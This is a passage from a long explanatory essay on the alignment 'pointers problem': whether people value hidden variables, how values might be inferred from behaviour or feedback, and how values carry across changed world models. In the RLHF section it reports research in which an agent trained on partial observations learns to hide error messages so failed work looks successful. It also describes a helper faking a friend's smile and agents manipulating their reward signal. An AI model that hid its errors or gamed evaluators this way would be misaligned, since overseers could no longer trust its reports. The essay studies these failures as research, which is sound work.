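The 2018 survey fits this reading. The machine supplied enhanced versions of loved ones in both scenarios, but refusals fell from 58% to 32% when the real ones had chosen to enter it and could no longer be reached. But refusals could have fallen for other reasons, such as reality being lonelier with everyone gone or the machine seeming safer because they had entered it.

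People also accept artificial pleasure more readily when they can keep their contact with the world. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared the machine with a pill that produces pleasant experiences. They found that 29% of participants accepted the machine, while 53% accepted the pill, which doesn't change how a person perceives her surroundings.

Even if a person's happiness depends only on her state of mind, it is a latent variable for anyone else who cares about it, because her state of mind is hidden from them. Research on the word "happy" therefore need not favour the sceptics. *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* (2009) describes an experiment by the philosopher Dan Haybron about a man who thinks his life is going well when it is going catastrophically. Participants judged that he was happy but lacked well-being. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness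 and well-being*, later found that even "doing well" and "good life" depend far more on a person's state of mind than on her circumstances.

### Is there one set of values to find?

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, objected that Wentworth's ideal agent makes the problem look harder than it is. The agent has one utility function and one world model, and a helper must find exactly those. Steiner thinks people have neither. A human is a physical system that we can describe in many ways, and different descriptions attribute different values to it.

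Steiner compares values to rational approximations of pi. The number 3 is easy to remember but off by about 0.14, while 22/7 is off by about 0.001 and 355/113 by less than a millionth. None of them is the true rational approximation of pi, and which one to use depends on how much precision you need and how much complexity you can tolerate. Human values, he says, involve vastly more such trade-offs. An AI therefore cannot maximise a person's true values. It can only model her in some reasonable way and satisfy the values in that model. He finds this somewhat reassuring, because people can have a say in what counts as reasonable, for instance by asking the AI to treat some of their habits as biases.

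When Wentworth questioned this, Steiner explained that he meant the various descriptions others can give of a person, not the levels of description that person uses. Wentworth agreed that one can describe a person as wanting different things at different levels, but denied that "human values" therefore lacks a unique referent. Suppose a programmer writes a utility function and a world model into a robot. An engineer could describe the robot as a circuit or as a sequence of machine instructions, and might attribute different goals to it at each level. But "the utility function I wrote into the robot" refers to the same function whichever description the engineer uses.

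This answers the general argument, but the robot's utility function is unique because somebody wrote it. Nobody wrote one for humans, so whether human brains contain anything similarly definite is a question about brains that Wentworth's example can't settle.

His second reply does not depend on uniqueness. Wentworth agrees that human preferences are probably only a partial order, in which some pairs of options have no ranking. One can represent such preferences by a set of utility functions instead of a single one. The person prefers option a to option b when every function in the set gives a the higher expected utility:

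E[u(X) | do(a)] > E[u(X) | do(b)] for every u in the set

Let one function be 1 if the friend is happy, and another be 1 if she knows that her business partner is cheating her. The agent now has three options, with these expected utilities:

| Option | She is happy | She knows the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.6 | 0 |
| Cook dinner and say nothing | 0.8 | 0 |
| Tell her | 0.3 | 1 |

A slightly weaker rule that allows ties ranks dinner above doing nothing, because dinner is at least as good on both counts and better on one. Neither rule can rank dinner against telling her. Both columns depend on latent variables (her happiness and her knowledge), so a helper with a different ontology would have to find counterparts for both. Giving up a complete ranking therefore means the helper has more functions to translate, and each is as hard to translate as before.

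The same is true of Steiner's proposal. Every reasonable model of a person that includes values will specify what those values are about, and most of the values will be about things the person infers. His proposal changes what counts as success, because several translations might be acceptable, whereas Wentworth was looking for one.

### Motivations that depend on context

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in *The shard theory of human values* (2022), departs more radically from the ideal agent. It starts with how a brain might learn. When a baby happens to sip some juice, a hard-wired circuit that detects sugar triggers a reward. The reward strengthens whatever computations led to the sip, so the baby becomes more likely to reach for juice in similar situations. As the baby's world model improves, it comes to include juice that is out of sight, and the same computations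 begin to favour plans that lead to it.

Pope and Turner call a group of computations with this kind of shared history a shard. An adult has many shards, and different situations activate different ones. When the active shards push toward different actions, one may prevail or the result may be a compromise. For example, a man might ruin his suit to pull a drowning child from a pond but ignore a charity's letter the same evening, because the sight of the child activates a motivation that the letter does not. On this account, the brain doesn't contain a utility function. At best, a utility function might roughly describe how conflicts between shards are resolved.

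If this is right, the ideal agent misdescribes people in an important respect, but this is a much weaker objection to the idea that people value latents. The juice behind the sofa is a latent variable, and the baby's motivation now depends on it. Turner and Pope treat human beings as encouraging evidence in *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment* (2022). They observe that people reliably come to care about real things such as dogs and friends, although the genome cannot define either in terms of the concepts a person will later learn. Some ordinary learning process must therefore connect motivations to latents. That is a good reason to study the process, but it does not explain how a helper with different concepts should identify the same dog.

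Shard theory suggests that the premise is true of some motivations and false of others. A shard that responds to round faces and big eyes may also respond to a doll, which would make it closer to a function of observables. Context also creates a problem that the set of utility functions doesn't resolve. If the man ranks the same two outcomes differently depending on how the question comes up, a helper has to know which context should count. Shard theory is still a hypothesis. Pope and Turner argue for it from assumptions about how the brain learns and from its ability to explain familiar behaviour.

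### Valuing propositions instead of worlds

Some months before Wentworth's post, Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) had criticised the standard picture from another direction. It rejects the idea that a utility function must compute a number from a complete possible world. People do not build up their values from descriptions of particles, and the requirement also excludes some very simple preferences. Suppose you want somebody to press a button at some point, and do not care when. A program that reads through an endless history of the world can report success as soon as somebody presses the button. If nobody ever does, the program can never report failure, because the press might still be to come. So no program can compute this utility function from complete histories.

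Demski prefers a framework that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. It assigns a probability P and a desirability V to propositions, such as "she smiles" or "she is happy". One rule connects the two. If A and B cannot both be true, then

V(A or B) = [P(A)·V(A) + P(B)·V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

In other words, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by how likely each is. In the friend's case, "she smiles" has probability 0.66 and desirability 0.82, and "she does not smile" has probability 0.34 and desirability 0.18. The average is 0.6, which is what the agent expected before it looked. (Jeffrey ranked actions by how good the news of them would be, which can differ from the causal rule used earlier, but the difference does not affect this point.)

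The calculation doesn't involve complete worlds. In Bolker's version, any proposition can be divided into more specific ones, and this division need not end in fully specified worlds. An agent can therefore value her happiness without having a view about what it consists of at the level of atoms. This resolves one of Wentworth's puzzles: how people could have had values before anyone knew of quantum fields. The agent's preferences can also make sense even if there is no true utility computed from the actual values of every variable.

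But the helper has its own propositions, perhaps about nerve cells and hormones, and somebody still has to say which of them, if any, means that she is happy. The averaging rule doesn't settle this, because it only keeps one agent's desirabilities consistent with one another and doesn't constrain how two agents' propositions match up. So the framework moves the problem from the inputs of a function to the meanings of propositions.

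Demski's later guide to *The Pointers Problem* supports this reading, giving depression as an example of ontology mismatch. People talk about depression as a hidden condition that causes symptoms such as low mood and poor sleep. Many psychologists, Demski writes, believe it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, with no underlying condition. Someone who wants to end depression can give the proposition "nobody is depressed" a high desirability. An AI that models only the linked symptoms has no such proposition, and it could easily go wrong by trying to make people believe that depression is cured.

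### Values as something to be learned

So far we have treated the person's values as fixed and only their inputs as uncertain. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell dropped that assumption in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024). People are often wrong about what they want. For example, someone trains for years to be a lawyer, finds the work dreary, and says she has learned something about herself. How she could have learned this is puzzling, because she observes how the world is, and David Hume argued that no such facts settle how it ought to be.

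Wentworth and Lorell's answer is that the brain treats its own reward signals as evidence about its values. A feeling of satisfaction is to a person's values roughly what a thermometer reading is to the temperature. The friend example can show how this would work. Suppose a man does not know whether he values his friend's happiness or only her company, and gives each a probability of 0.5. She moves abroad and writes that she is thriving. If he values her happiness, he will feel glad with probability 0.8; if he values her company, with probability 0.3. He feels glad. The probability that he values her happiness rises to

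0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

Now suppose that he had taken a drug that makes him glad about everything. He would have felt glad under either hypothesis, so the feeling would not be evidence for either one, and the probability would stay at 0.5. Wentworth and Lorell use this to explain why people can find a drug intensely rewarding without concluding that they value the drug. People know that the drug caused the reward, so they discount it, as they would discount the reading of a thermometer held over a candle.

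The account adds a second layer to the pointers problem, because the utility function is itself a latent variable, like the friend's happiness it depends on. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell discuss what this second latent refers to. Harry Potter does not exist, but people have detailed beliefs about him, they learn more by reading the books, and someone who thinks he has blond hair is mistaken. Similarly, they suggest, a person can have a model of her values and improve it using the rewards as evidence, even if the model does not describe any physical object.

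The comparison allows a person to be wrong about her values without requiring a finished utility function somewhere in her brain, which partly answers Steiner. But the books leave many questions about Harry open, and those may have no right answer. The awkward consequence is that a question about her values may also have no right answer if her rewards leave it open, however long she reflects.

Wentworth returned to the subject in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), where he suggests that how appealing something feels when you imagine it is a measurement of your values. He distinguishes your values from what the people around you call good, which you may have absorbed without valuing it. A helper therefore has reason to be cautious about what a person says she values, since she may be repeating what her neighbours call good. The helper cannot feel how appealing things are to her, so it must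 rely mostly on what she does.

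## Can an agent's behaviour show which latent variables it values?

A thermostat's goal concerns only the reading on its sensor. If someone holds an ice pack against the sensor, the thermostat will overheat the room. *Locality of goals*, a post on what makes a system goal-directed, contrasts this with most human goals, which depend on things farther away in the environment. To learn a person's values from her choices, an observer would have to tell these two kinds of goal apart. Wentworth gave a short proof, in a discussion of locality under his own post, that choices alone are not enough to do this.

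### Two utility functions, one set of choices

Take an agent with a utility function u over all the variables X in its world model. Let o be everything the agent observes and a everything it does. Now define a second function:

u′(o, a) = E[u(X) | O = o, do(A = a)]

Averaging u over the latents, given what the agent saw and did, gives a new function whose only inputs are observations and actions. Statisticians call this step marginalising out the latents.

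Suppose an agent maximises u′ instead of u. When it considers an action, it doesn't yet know what it will observe, so it averages over the possibilities:

Σ P(o | do(a)) · u′(o, a) = E[u(X) | do(a)]

The sum runs over the possible observations. It equals the original expected utility because averaging the averages, weighted by probability, gives the overall average. So every action gets the same score from u′ as from u, and the two agents always choose alike. This holds for any u and any world model. It also holds for an agent that acts many times, if o and a stand for its whole record of observations and actions.

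For the agent whose friend may be happy, the table gives u′ for each action and observation, with the observation's probability in brackets.

| Action | Smile | No smile | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.82 (0.66) | 0.18 (0.34) | 0.60 |
| Cook dinner | 0.92 (0.78) | 0.36 (0.22) | 0.80 |

An agent that maximises the numbers in this table cooks dinner, and so does an agent that wants its friend to be happy.

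This is consistent with the earlier comparison, in which the agent that valued smiles behaved differently from the one that valued happiness. The agent that valued smiles ignored how the smile came about, whereas u′ takes the agent's action as an input. If the agent fakes the smile with a photograph, the smile scores only 0.6 under u′. Taking the memory pill doesn't raise the score, because u′ depends on what the agent did, not on what it remembers doing.

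Behaviour can rule out some accounts of what an agent values. An agent that turns down the photograph doesn't want only smiles, and someone who turns down Nozick's experience machine doesn't want only pleasant experiences. But an observer could still say that she gives a low score to entering the machine, whatever she experiences afterwards, and nothing she does would contradict this.

### A helper with a drug

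Suppose a helper has watched the agent long enough to learn every number in the table. The helper has a drug that forces the friend to smile but has no effect on her mood. If the helper gives her the drug, the agent will have done nothing and will see a smile, which has a value of 0.82 in the table. Dinner has a value of only 0.80, so the helper chooses the drug. A helper that had learned u would have scored the drug by how likely the friend was to be happy, which gives 0.6.

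The figure of 0.82 was correct as long as her smiles had their usual causes. It combines the agent's values with its beliefs about what causes smiles, and the drug makes those beliefs false.

The same thing can happen without a drug if the helper knows more than the agent. Suppose the helper finds out that the friend has started a job in which she must smile at everyone, so her smile is no longer evidence that she is happy. A helper with u would return the probability that she is happy to 0.6, while a helper with the table would still score each smile at 0.82.

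If you only want to predict the agent, it doesn't matter which function you have. But people want helpers that can do things they can't or know things they don't, and such a helper needs u.

The helper could ask the agent about the drug, and when the agent said no, add a row to its table. But it would have to ask again about each new action, and the answers would be only as reliable as the agent's understanding of what the action would do. Demski's guide to *The Pointers Problem* discusses a similar difficulty with the theorems that derive a utility function from choices. These theorems usually need far more choices than anyone could make. Leonard Savage's theorem, for instance, requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world, including one that gives a person a dry walk home if it rains and a soaking if it doesn't. Nobody will face a choice involving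 that assignment, and what a person prefers in her actual circumstances is little evidence of what she would prefer in such different ones.

### People the agent can't affect

An agent's choices also don't show how much it cares about things it can't influence. When utility is a sum, the term for the stranger in Mumbai doesn't affect the agent's decisions, so an observer could multiply that term by ten, or by minus one, and still predict every choice.

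A reader of Wentworth's post suggested that people can affect almost anyone, at least slightly. For example, a person can do a tiny amount for prisoners in North Korea by voting for politicians who might help them, lobbying, or giving money. An observer could measure how much she does, adjusting for how large a sacrifice it is for her, since a hundred dollars might be ten hours' work for one donor and 17 minutes' investment income for another.

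Wentworth replied that choices contain too little information for this. Suppose a donor can give a dollar to one of five people. An observer learns whom she ranked first, but not which of the 24 possible orders she ranked the other four in, or how much more she cared about one than another. He also pointed out that the observer has to decide who counts as a person whose welfare matters. The donor's answer to that is part of her world model, so the observer would need to translate it first.

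Another reader objected that a gift to a clean-water charity in Africa doesn't show that the donor cares more about clean water than about AIDS in Pakistan. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man walks into a room and kisses his girlfriend, who is also the tallest woman there and the one nearest the door. You already need to know a good deal about people to tell which of these descriptions he acted on. The first reader answered that this depends on how much you observe, because someone who watched the man enter many rooms would work it out.

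That seems right about the girlfriend, since she will eventually be in a room with a taller woman. It helps less with distant strangers, because most people do so little for them that there is hardly any behaviour to observe. It can't help at all with people no one can affect, such as the dead, whose wishes many people still care about.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

An observer could try to fill these gaps by preferring simple explanations. This may work for u and u′ if the observer has the agent's world model and knows that the agent is rational, because "1 if she is happy" is shorter than a table of smiles and actions. But people are not perfectly rational, so an observer has to work out what they want and how they depart from rationality at the same time.

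*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that favouring simple explanations isn't enough to infer an irrational person's preferences, even if the observer knows how the environment works and knows her policy π, meaning what she would do in every situation. The paper represents the person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, which scores actions in each state, and p is her planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all her skill and biases. A pair is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π.

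Many pairs are compatible. If the agent cooks its friend dinner, here are four explanations:

| What the agent wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Its friend to be happy | It picks the best action |
| Its friend to be unhappy | It picks the worst action for its goal |
| Nothing | It follows a fixed routine |
| To do exactly what it does | It picks the action with the highest immediate reward |

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. So without assumptions about the planner, behaviour puts no limit on what the person might want. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that a helper has no safe choice either, because whatever it does, its loss under some compatible reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

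They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that generates it. No compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy, because applying p to R produces the policy. Each of the last two explanations in the table consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so both are among the simplest available. The second explanation is the first with two minus signs added, so it is about as simple. These results assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the right answer happened to be very short. They still hold if the measure counts how long the program takes to run.

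Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would recognise as correct is more complex than the silly ones, because it would have to specify the strength of every bias. For example, people will pay more for something if they have just been thinking about a large, irrelevant number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, so the choice of explanation contains information that the behaviour doesn't. The conjecture is plausible, but the more worrying result doesn't depend on it. Even if the correct explanation were among the simplest, an explanation with exactly opposite values would be nearly as simple.

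Yet people judge one another's wishes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. These are called normative assumptions because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and which goals are likely. One might be that people rarely do the opposite of what they want. A few such assumptions might let an observer learn the rest from data. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an early attempt in which a program first assumes that a person is rational apart from random errors, then adjusts its model of her planning to fit her systematic mistakes.

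### Inferring what someone believes

One way to make the problem solvable is to assume that the observer knows what the agent wants and is trying to find out what it believes. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine gives the example of a doctor choosing between two treatments, where a hidden condition determines which one works. Suppose the doctor believes that treatment A cures a fraction p of patients who have the condition, and treatment B a fraction q of those who don't. An experimenter arranges for patients to have the condition with probability α, and tells the doctor what α is. As α rises, the doctor switches from B to A when

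αp = (1 − α)q

If this happens at α = 0.25, the doctor must believe that p is three times q.

Levine presents a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Everitt that applies this trick repeatedly. If an agent does nearly as well as possible under a wide range of interventions, including some that hide part of what it normally sees, an observer who knows its utility function can recover an approximate causal model of everything that affects that utility. The model is exact if the agent never makes a mistake. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't alter the variables its utility depends on, and that the observer can ask an unlimited number of questions. Levine lists how many would be enough in practice as an open problem. The theorem also doesn't show whether or how the agent represents the model internally.

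Because such an agent succeeds almost everywhere, the model the observer recovers is close to the truth. But human beliefs are often wrong, and a helper needs to know about the mistakes. Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine tried to infer them in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018). They assume that a person who seems to act badly may be acting sensibly given a mistaken idea of how the world responds. Their algorithm uses her behaviour on tasks with known goals to infer the beliefs that would make her actions close to the best available.

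Even when a person's goals are known, her behaviour on one task isn't enough to show what she believes. If she is steering towards a target, her actions fit the belief that every action leads straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals, since no such belief would fit them all. They also try assuming that her beliefs are fairly close to the truth.

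They tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as the different tasks. Players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The algorithm inferred that they expected the game to run more slowly than it did. A helper then used the inferred beliefs to work out where each player was trying to go next, and fired whichever thruster would actually take the lander there. Players made successful landings significantly more often with this help. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

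This is good evidence that the help worked, but weaker evidence that the algorithm found what the players believed. Nobody knows the players' true beliefs, so the researchers judged the inferred ones by how much the help improved play. The help also reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, which might have made the game easier whatever the players believed. The simulations are more convincing evidence that the algorithm can infer beliefs, because the researchers knew what the simulated players believed and the algorithm recovered it accurately.

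In another simulation, the goals were unknown and had to be inferred. A standard method, which assumed that the simulated person understood her world, inferred the wrong goals. The same method recovered the goals accurately when given the beliefs that the new algorithm had learned from other tasks. A method that tried to learn goals and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than this, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

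The lander's pilot and the helper disagree about how fast things fall, but both describe the game using the lander's position, speed and angle. The medieval physician's mistake is more fundamental, because he and a modern doctor disagree about which variables exist. The inferred models were also small, with at most seven adjustable numbers in the continuous tasks, and a model of a person's beliefs about her friends would need far more.

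### Feedback from people who see only part of the picture

Developers often train AI systems on people's judgements instead of their everyday behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of things the system has done and say which they prefer. A program infers a reward function from these comparisons, and the system then learns to score highly on it. If evaluators see everything that happens and make only random errors of a known kind, enough comparisons determine how good they think each course of events is, up to a constant that doesn't affect which is best.

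Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model evaluators who see only part of what happened. The evaluator forms a belief about the rest and prefers whichever option has the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF ignores this step, so it learns how good things look to the evaluator, which is an average over latents, like u′.

In one example, an AI agent has to install two programs, and the evaluator sees only a log, from which the agent can hide error messages. When the log doesn't mention the second program, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. If she thinks hiding is unlikely, the agent learns in training to hide its errors, so the log looks clean even when an installation has failed.

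Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can choose to produce a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. If she tends to assume that no message means the agent did nothing, the agent learns in training to produce the log every time.

Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation, because the evaluator overestimates the results more than she otherwise would. They call the second overjustification, because the agent sacrifices real value to keep her from underestimating the results. They prove that if the state of the world fully determines what the evaluator sees, any policy that looks best to her but isn't must show at least one of these failures, compared with a truly best policy that she rated lower. The problem would disappear if she knew exactly how the agent behaved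 and how the world worked, but she would then have little need to observe the agent.

The obvious remedy is to take the evaluator's beliefs into account. Suppose the designers know exactly what she would believe after seeing anything. Lang and colleagues show that her feedback still leaves some reward functions indistinguishable, namely those that differ only in ways that cancel out when averaged over her beliefs. In the friend example, imagine an evaluator who sees only whether the friend smiles. "1 if she is happy, 0 if not" fits her feedback. So does a function that gives −1 if the friend is happy and smiling, 9 if she is unhappy and smiling, and the same values as before if she isn't smiling, because the average value of a smile is unchanged:

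(0.54 × (−1) + 0.12 × 9) / 0.66 ≈ 0.82

A system that maximised this function would try to make her miserable and smiling.

Further assumptions can remove the ambiguity. If the designers know that only happiness matters to the evaluator, and not the combination of happiness and smiling, they have just two unknown values, and her feedback determines the difference between them. In the long log example, assuming that the total value is a sum of rewards for each state is enough to identify what she wants. The same assumption isn't enough in the example with hidden errors, because when the installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. Her feedback therefore reveals only the average value of the two cases.

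Lang and colleagues tried the remedy in four simulated versions of these examples. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of them, while the corrected version found it in three. The theory predicts that some ambiguity remains in the case where the corrected version failed, and also in one where it succeeded, which the researchers attribute to luck. They prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But in one of their cases where ambiguity does remain, some reward functions that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse results than ignoring the evaluator's beliefs altogether.

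It would be very hard to specify a real evaluator's beliefs about every possible state of a complicated system, and she doesn't have such beliefs anyway. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only her expectations about the features she cares about. They also suggest letting her question the AI about what she can't see, but note that this would require translating from the AI's ontology into hers.

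### Looking inside

In each of these studies, the researchers get an answer by assuming they already know part of it. Richens and Everitt take the agent's utility function as given, and Reddy and colleagues take the goals of the training tasks as given. Lang and colleagues assume they know the evaluator's beliefs and how she makes errors. All of them describe the human and the helper with the same set of states, so an observer who has solved the inference problem would still have to deal with mismatched ontologies.

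An observer could also get evidence from how the agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker with Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob win, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

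If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code. One version of the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But reading the code works only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the same question arises for whatever serves as symbols in a human brain, where nobody has labelled the variables.

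## How can one utility function apply to many models of the world?

Even if an observer gets past these difficulties and knows someone's utility function exactly, the function's inputs are still the variables of one world model. An agent that learns will consider many models and sometimes replace the one it uses. Peter de Blanc, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), gives the example of an agent built to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers gave it classical physics and defined temperature by the motion of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, it has nothing to compute the temperature from.

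### Valuing only the percepts

A designer can avoid an ontological crisis by defining utility over percepts alone, because an agent's possible percepts stay the same when its ontology changes. Hutter did this with AIXI, which receives its reward as part of each percept. De Blanc rejects this approach because people build agents to change the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. The signal also comes from a system outside the utility function, and the agent may try to manipulate that system.

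Wyeth and Hutter allow AIXI any continuous utility function of its whole history, meaning that a long enough initial stretch of the history nearly determines the utility. They need this condition to guarantee that a best policy exists. Without it, an agent might get utility 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, and it could then always do better by waiting one more step.

This larger class of functions includes any continuous u′ that comes from averaging a utility function u over the latents, and u′ leads to the same choices as u. But to write down u′, somebody has to compute the expected value of u in every program in the agent's mixture. That requires first solving the translation problem of what "she is happy" refers to in each program.

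Percepts can also run out, because some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing them. No algorithm can filter out all such programs. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent can take a reward of 1 at every step or try for a reward of 2. Each try has a 1/2 chance of ending the percepts instead. The reward at step t has a weight of 2 to the power of −t. If the end of the percepts means death, with no further reward, then always taking 1 has an expected value of 1, and always trying for 2 has an expected value of 2/3.

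But the end of the percepts might only mean that the program has no further predictions. The agent can then represent its ignorance with a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions without weights, and judge each policy by the distribution that is worst for it. The worst that can follow is a reward of 1 per step, so always trying for 2 has a value of 4/3 and becomes the better policy. The percepts can't show which interpretation is correct, because the two differ only in what happens after the percepts end. People who buy life insurance care about what happens after their own percepts end, but a function of those percepts has the same value whether or not the insurer pays.

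### Describing the variable in advance

The designer of Hibbard's agent doesn't know which variables its learned model will contain, so she gives the agent a description, and the agent looks for a variable that fits it. The description might be text, a picture or a sound recording. An agent meant to keep John Smith healthy, for example, has to find something in its model that fits the description of John Smith, and then something that fits the description of his health.

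How well this works depends on what the designer knows. She knows all the rules of chess, so she can write a utility function for it directly in terms of the model. If she knew nothing about the environment, she couldn't describe anything in it. Hibbard places the physical world between these extremes. He thinks people also learn a model first and then attach their motivations to things they find in it, such as their mothers.

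In Hibbard's toy environment, the designer describes the variable that the agent has to match as the one that neither of the agent's two observables shows. The environment has three true-or-false variables, s, r and v, and the agent observes only s and v. At each step, the value of s moves to r and the value of r moves to v. The new value of s is true if exactly one of the old values of r and v was true, except that with probability 0.01 it is reversed.

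During a training period, the agent has a temporary utility function that makes it explore. Its observations follow a seven-step pattern. Tracking a position in that pattern takes at least three true-or-false variables, which have eight combinations, because two have only four. If the agent overwrites its observables for a few steps and then stops, the pattern usually resumes where it would have been without the interruption, so the position must be stored outside the observables. Hibbard argues that the shortest model that fits has three environment variables with the rules above. He wrote a program that checked 1,458 candidates, and only these rules produced the pattern. In this model the description fits one variable, r′, and the agent switches to its permanent utility function.

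Hibbard admits that a learned model might contain no hidden variable that matches the description, or several. The agent would then fail, or would have to keep learning in the hope of finding a match. He treats the description as an assumption about the environment, and he expects the designers of real agents to know enough to make good assumptions. He leaves aside how the matching would work, which is a large omission for the pointers problem because Wentworth was asking how to match variables.

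A wrong match would be harder to notice than a missing one. Suppose a utility function identifies a friend's happiness as "the hidden condition that makes her smile more often". In a model with moods, this description refers to her happiness. In a model where she smiles more in company, it refers to having company, so the agent will fill her house with guests. In a model that only draws smiles at random, it refers to nothing.

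Hibbard's agent uses only the most probable model it has found, so it needs only one match at a time. New evidence may change which model is most probable, and Hibbard accepts that the match may change too. An agent could therefore start out valuing her happiness and end up valuing her having company, even though no one changed its description.

### Translating one model into another

De Blanc's method compares how the two models behave, so it works without a description. Both models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent's action and the previous state determine the probability of moving to each new state, and the new state determines the probability of each observation. The matrix Tˣ holds the transition probabilities for action x, and the matrix A holds the observation probabilities. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 marks the new one.

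The agent's utility function U is defined on the old states. To extend it, de Blanc uses an interpretation map φ, which assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state s is then the average

U₁(s) = Σ φ(s′ | s) · U(s′)

where s′ runs over the old states.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on how the states behave. If the two models differ only in the names of their states, φ should pair up the matching states, and if the models are nearly the same, φ should come close to doing so. He expects them to be similar, since they are models of the same reality. So he also looks for a map φ⁻¹ from old states to new ones, which need not be an exact inverse, and requires each model to simulate the other. For example, the agent could translate the current state from the new model into the old one, apply an action there, and translate the result back. This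 should give nearly the same prediction as applying the action directly in the new model.

He measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution Q from a distribution P:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) · log(P(i) / Q(i))

The sum runs over the possible outcomes i. The divergence is zero when P and Q agree, grows as Q gives less probability to outcomes that P considers likely, and is infinite if Q rules out something that P allows. De Blanc takes the direct prediction as P and the detour as Q. Each column of a matrix is a probability distribution, so he adds up the divergences of the columns. His program then looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

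Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the last two terms, which would multiply matrices of incompatible sizes. The version above follows his explanation in words, according to which A₀φ should be close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.)

He tries the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five places.

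The program started from random maps and improved them by hill-climbing, making small changes and keeping those that helped. Different runs got stuck at different solutions. The table shows the best result from ten runs, with the utilities it implies for the agent's goal and for a second goal that de Blanc did not consider.

| New place | Corresponding old place | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is the old second place |
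|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as de Blanc thought it should, but the simulation is only approximate. Suppose the agent is at the left end and steps right. According to the new model, it is now certainly in the second place. Predicting the same step through the old model gives the second place a probability of 0.715 and the third 0.270, with nearly all the rest on the first. The divergence for this step is log(1/0.715), or about 0.34. The translation is least accurate for the middle place. If the agent translates it into the old model and back, it gets the middle place again with a probability of only 0.276, and each neighbouring place is more likely.

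The right end is also an easy goal to preserve, because the agent can see it. Exactly one state in each model produces that percept, so an agent that valued only the percept would have gone to the same place. The second place is a fairer test, since it looks like every other place between the ends. The map gives a reasonable answer for this goal, assigning full utility to the new second place and about half to the middle. But de Blanc checks his result only against intuition, and it is less intuitively clear what an agent that wanted to stand second from the left in a corridor of four should want in the new model.

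De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also assumes that both models have the same actions and observations. A person and an AI system with cameras all over a city have different ones, so the method would need extending before it could translate a person's values into the AI's model.

The method always produces a translation, even if the old states described things that don't exist, such as the moods of ghosts. The probabilities that φ gives for each new state have to add up to 1, so every new state is matched to one or more old states. A large remaining divergence could serve as a warning, but de Blanc doesn't propose a level at which the agent should give up.

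### A fixed core model

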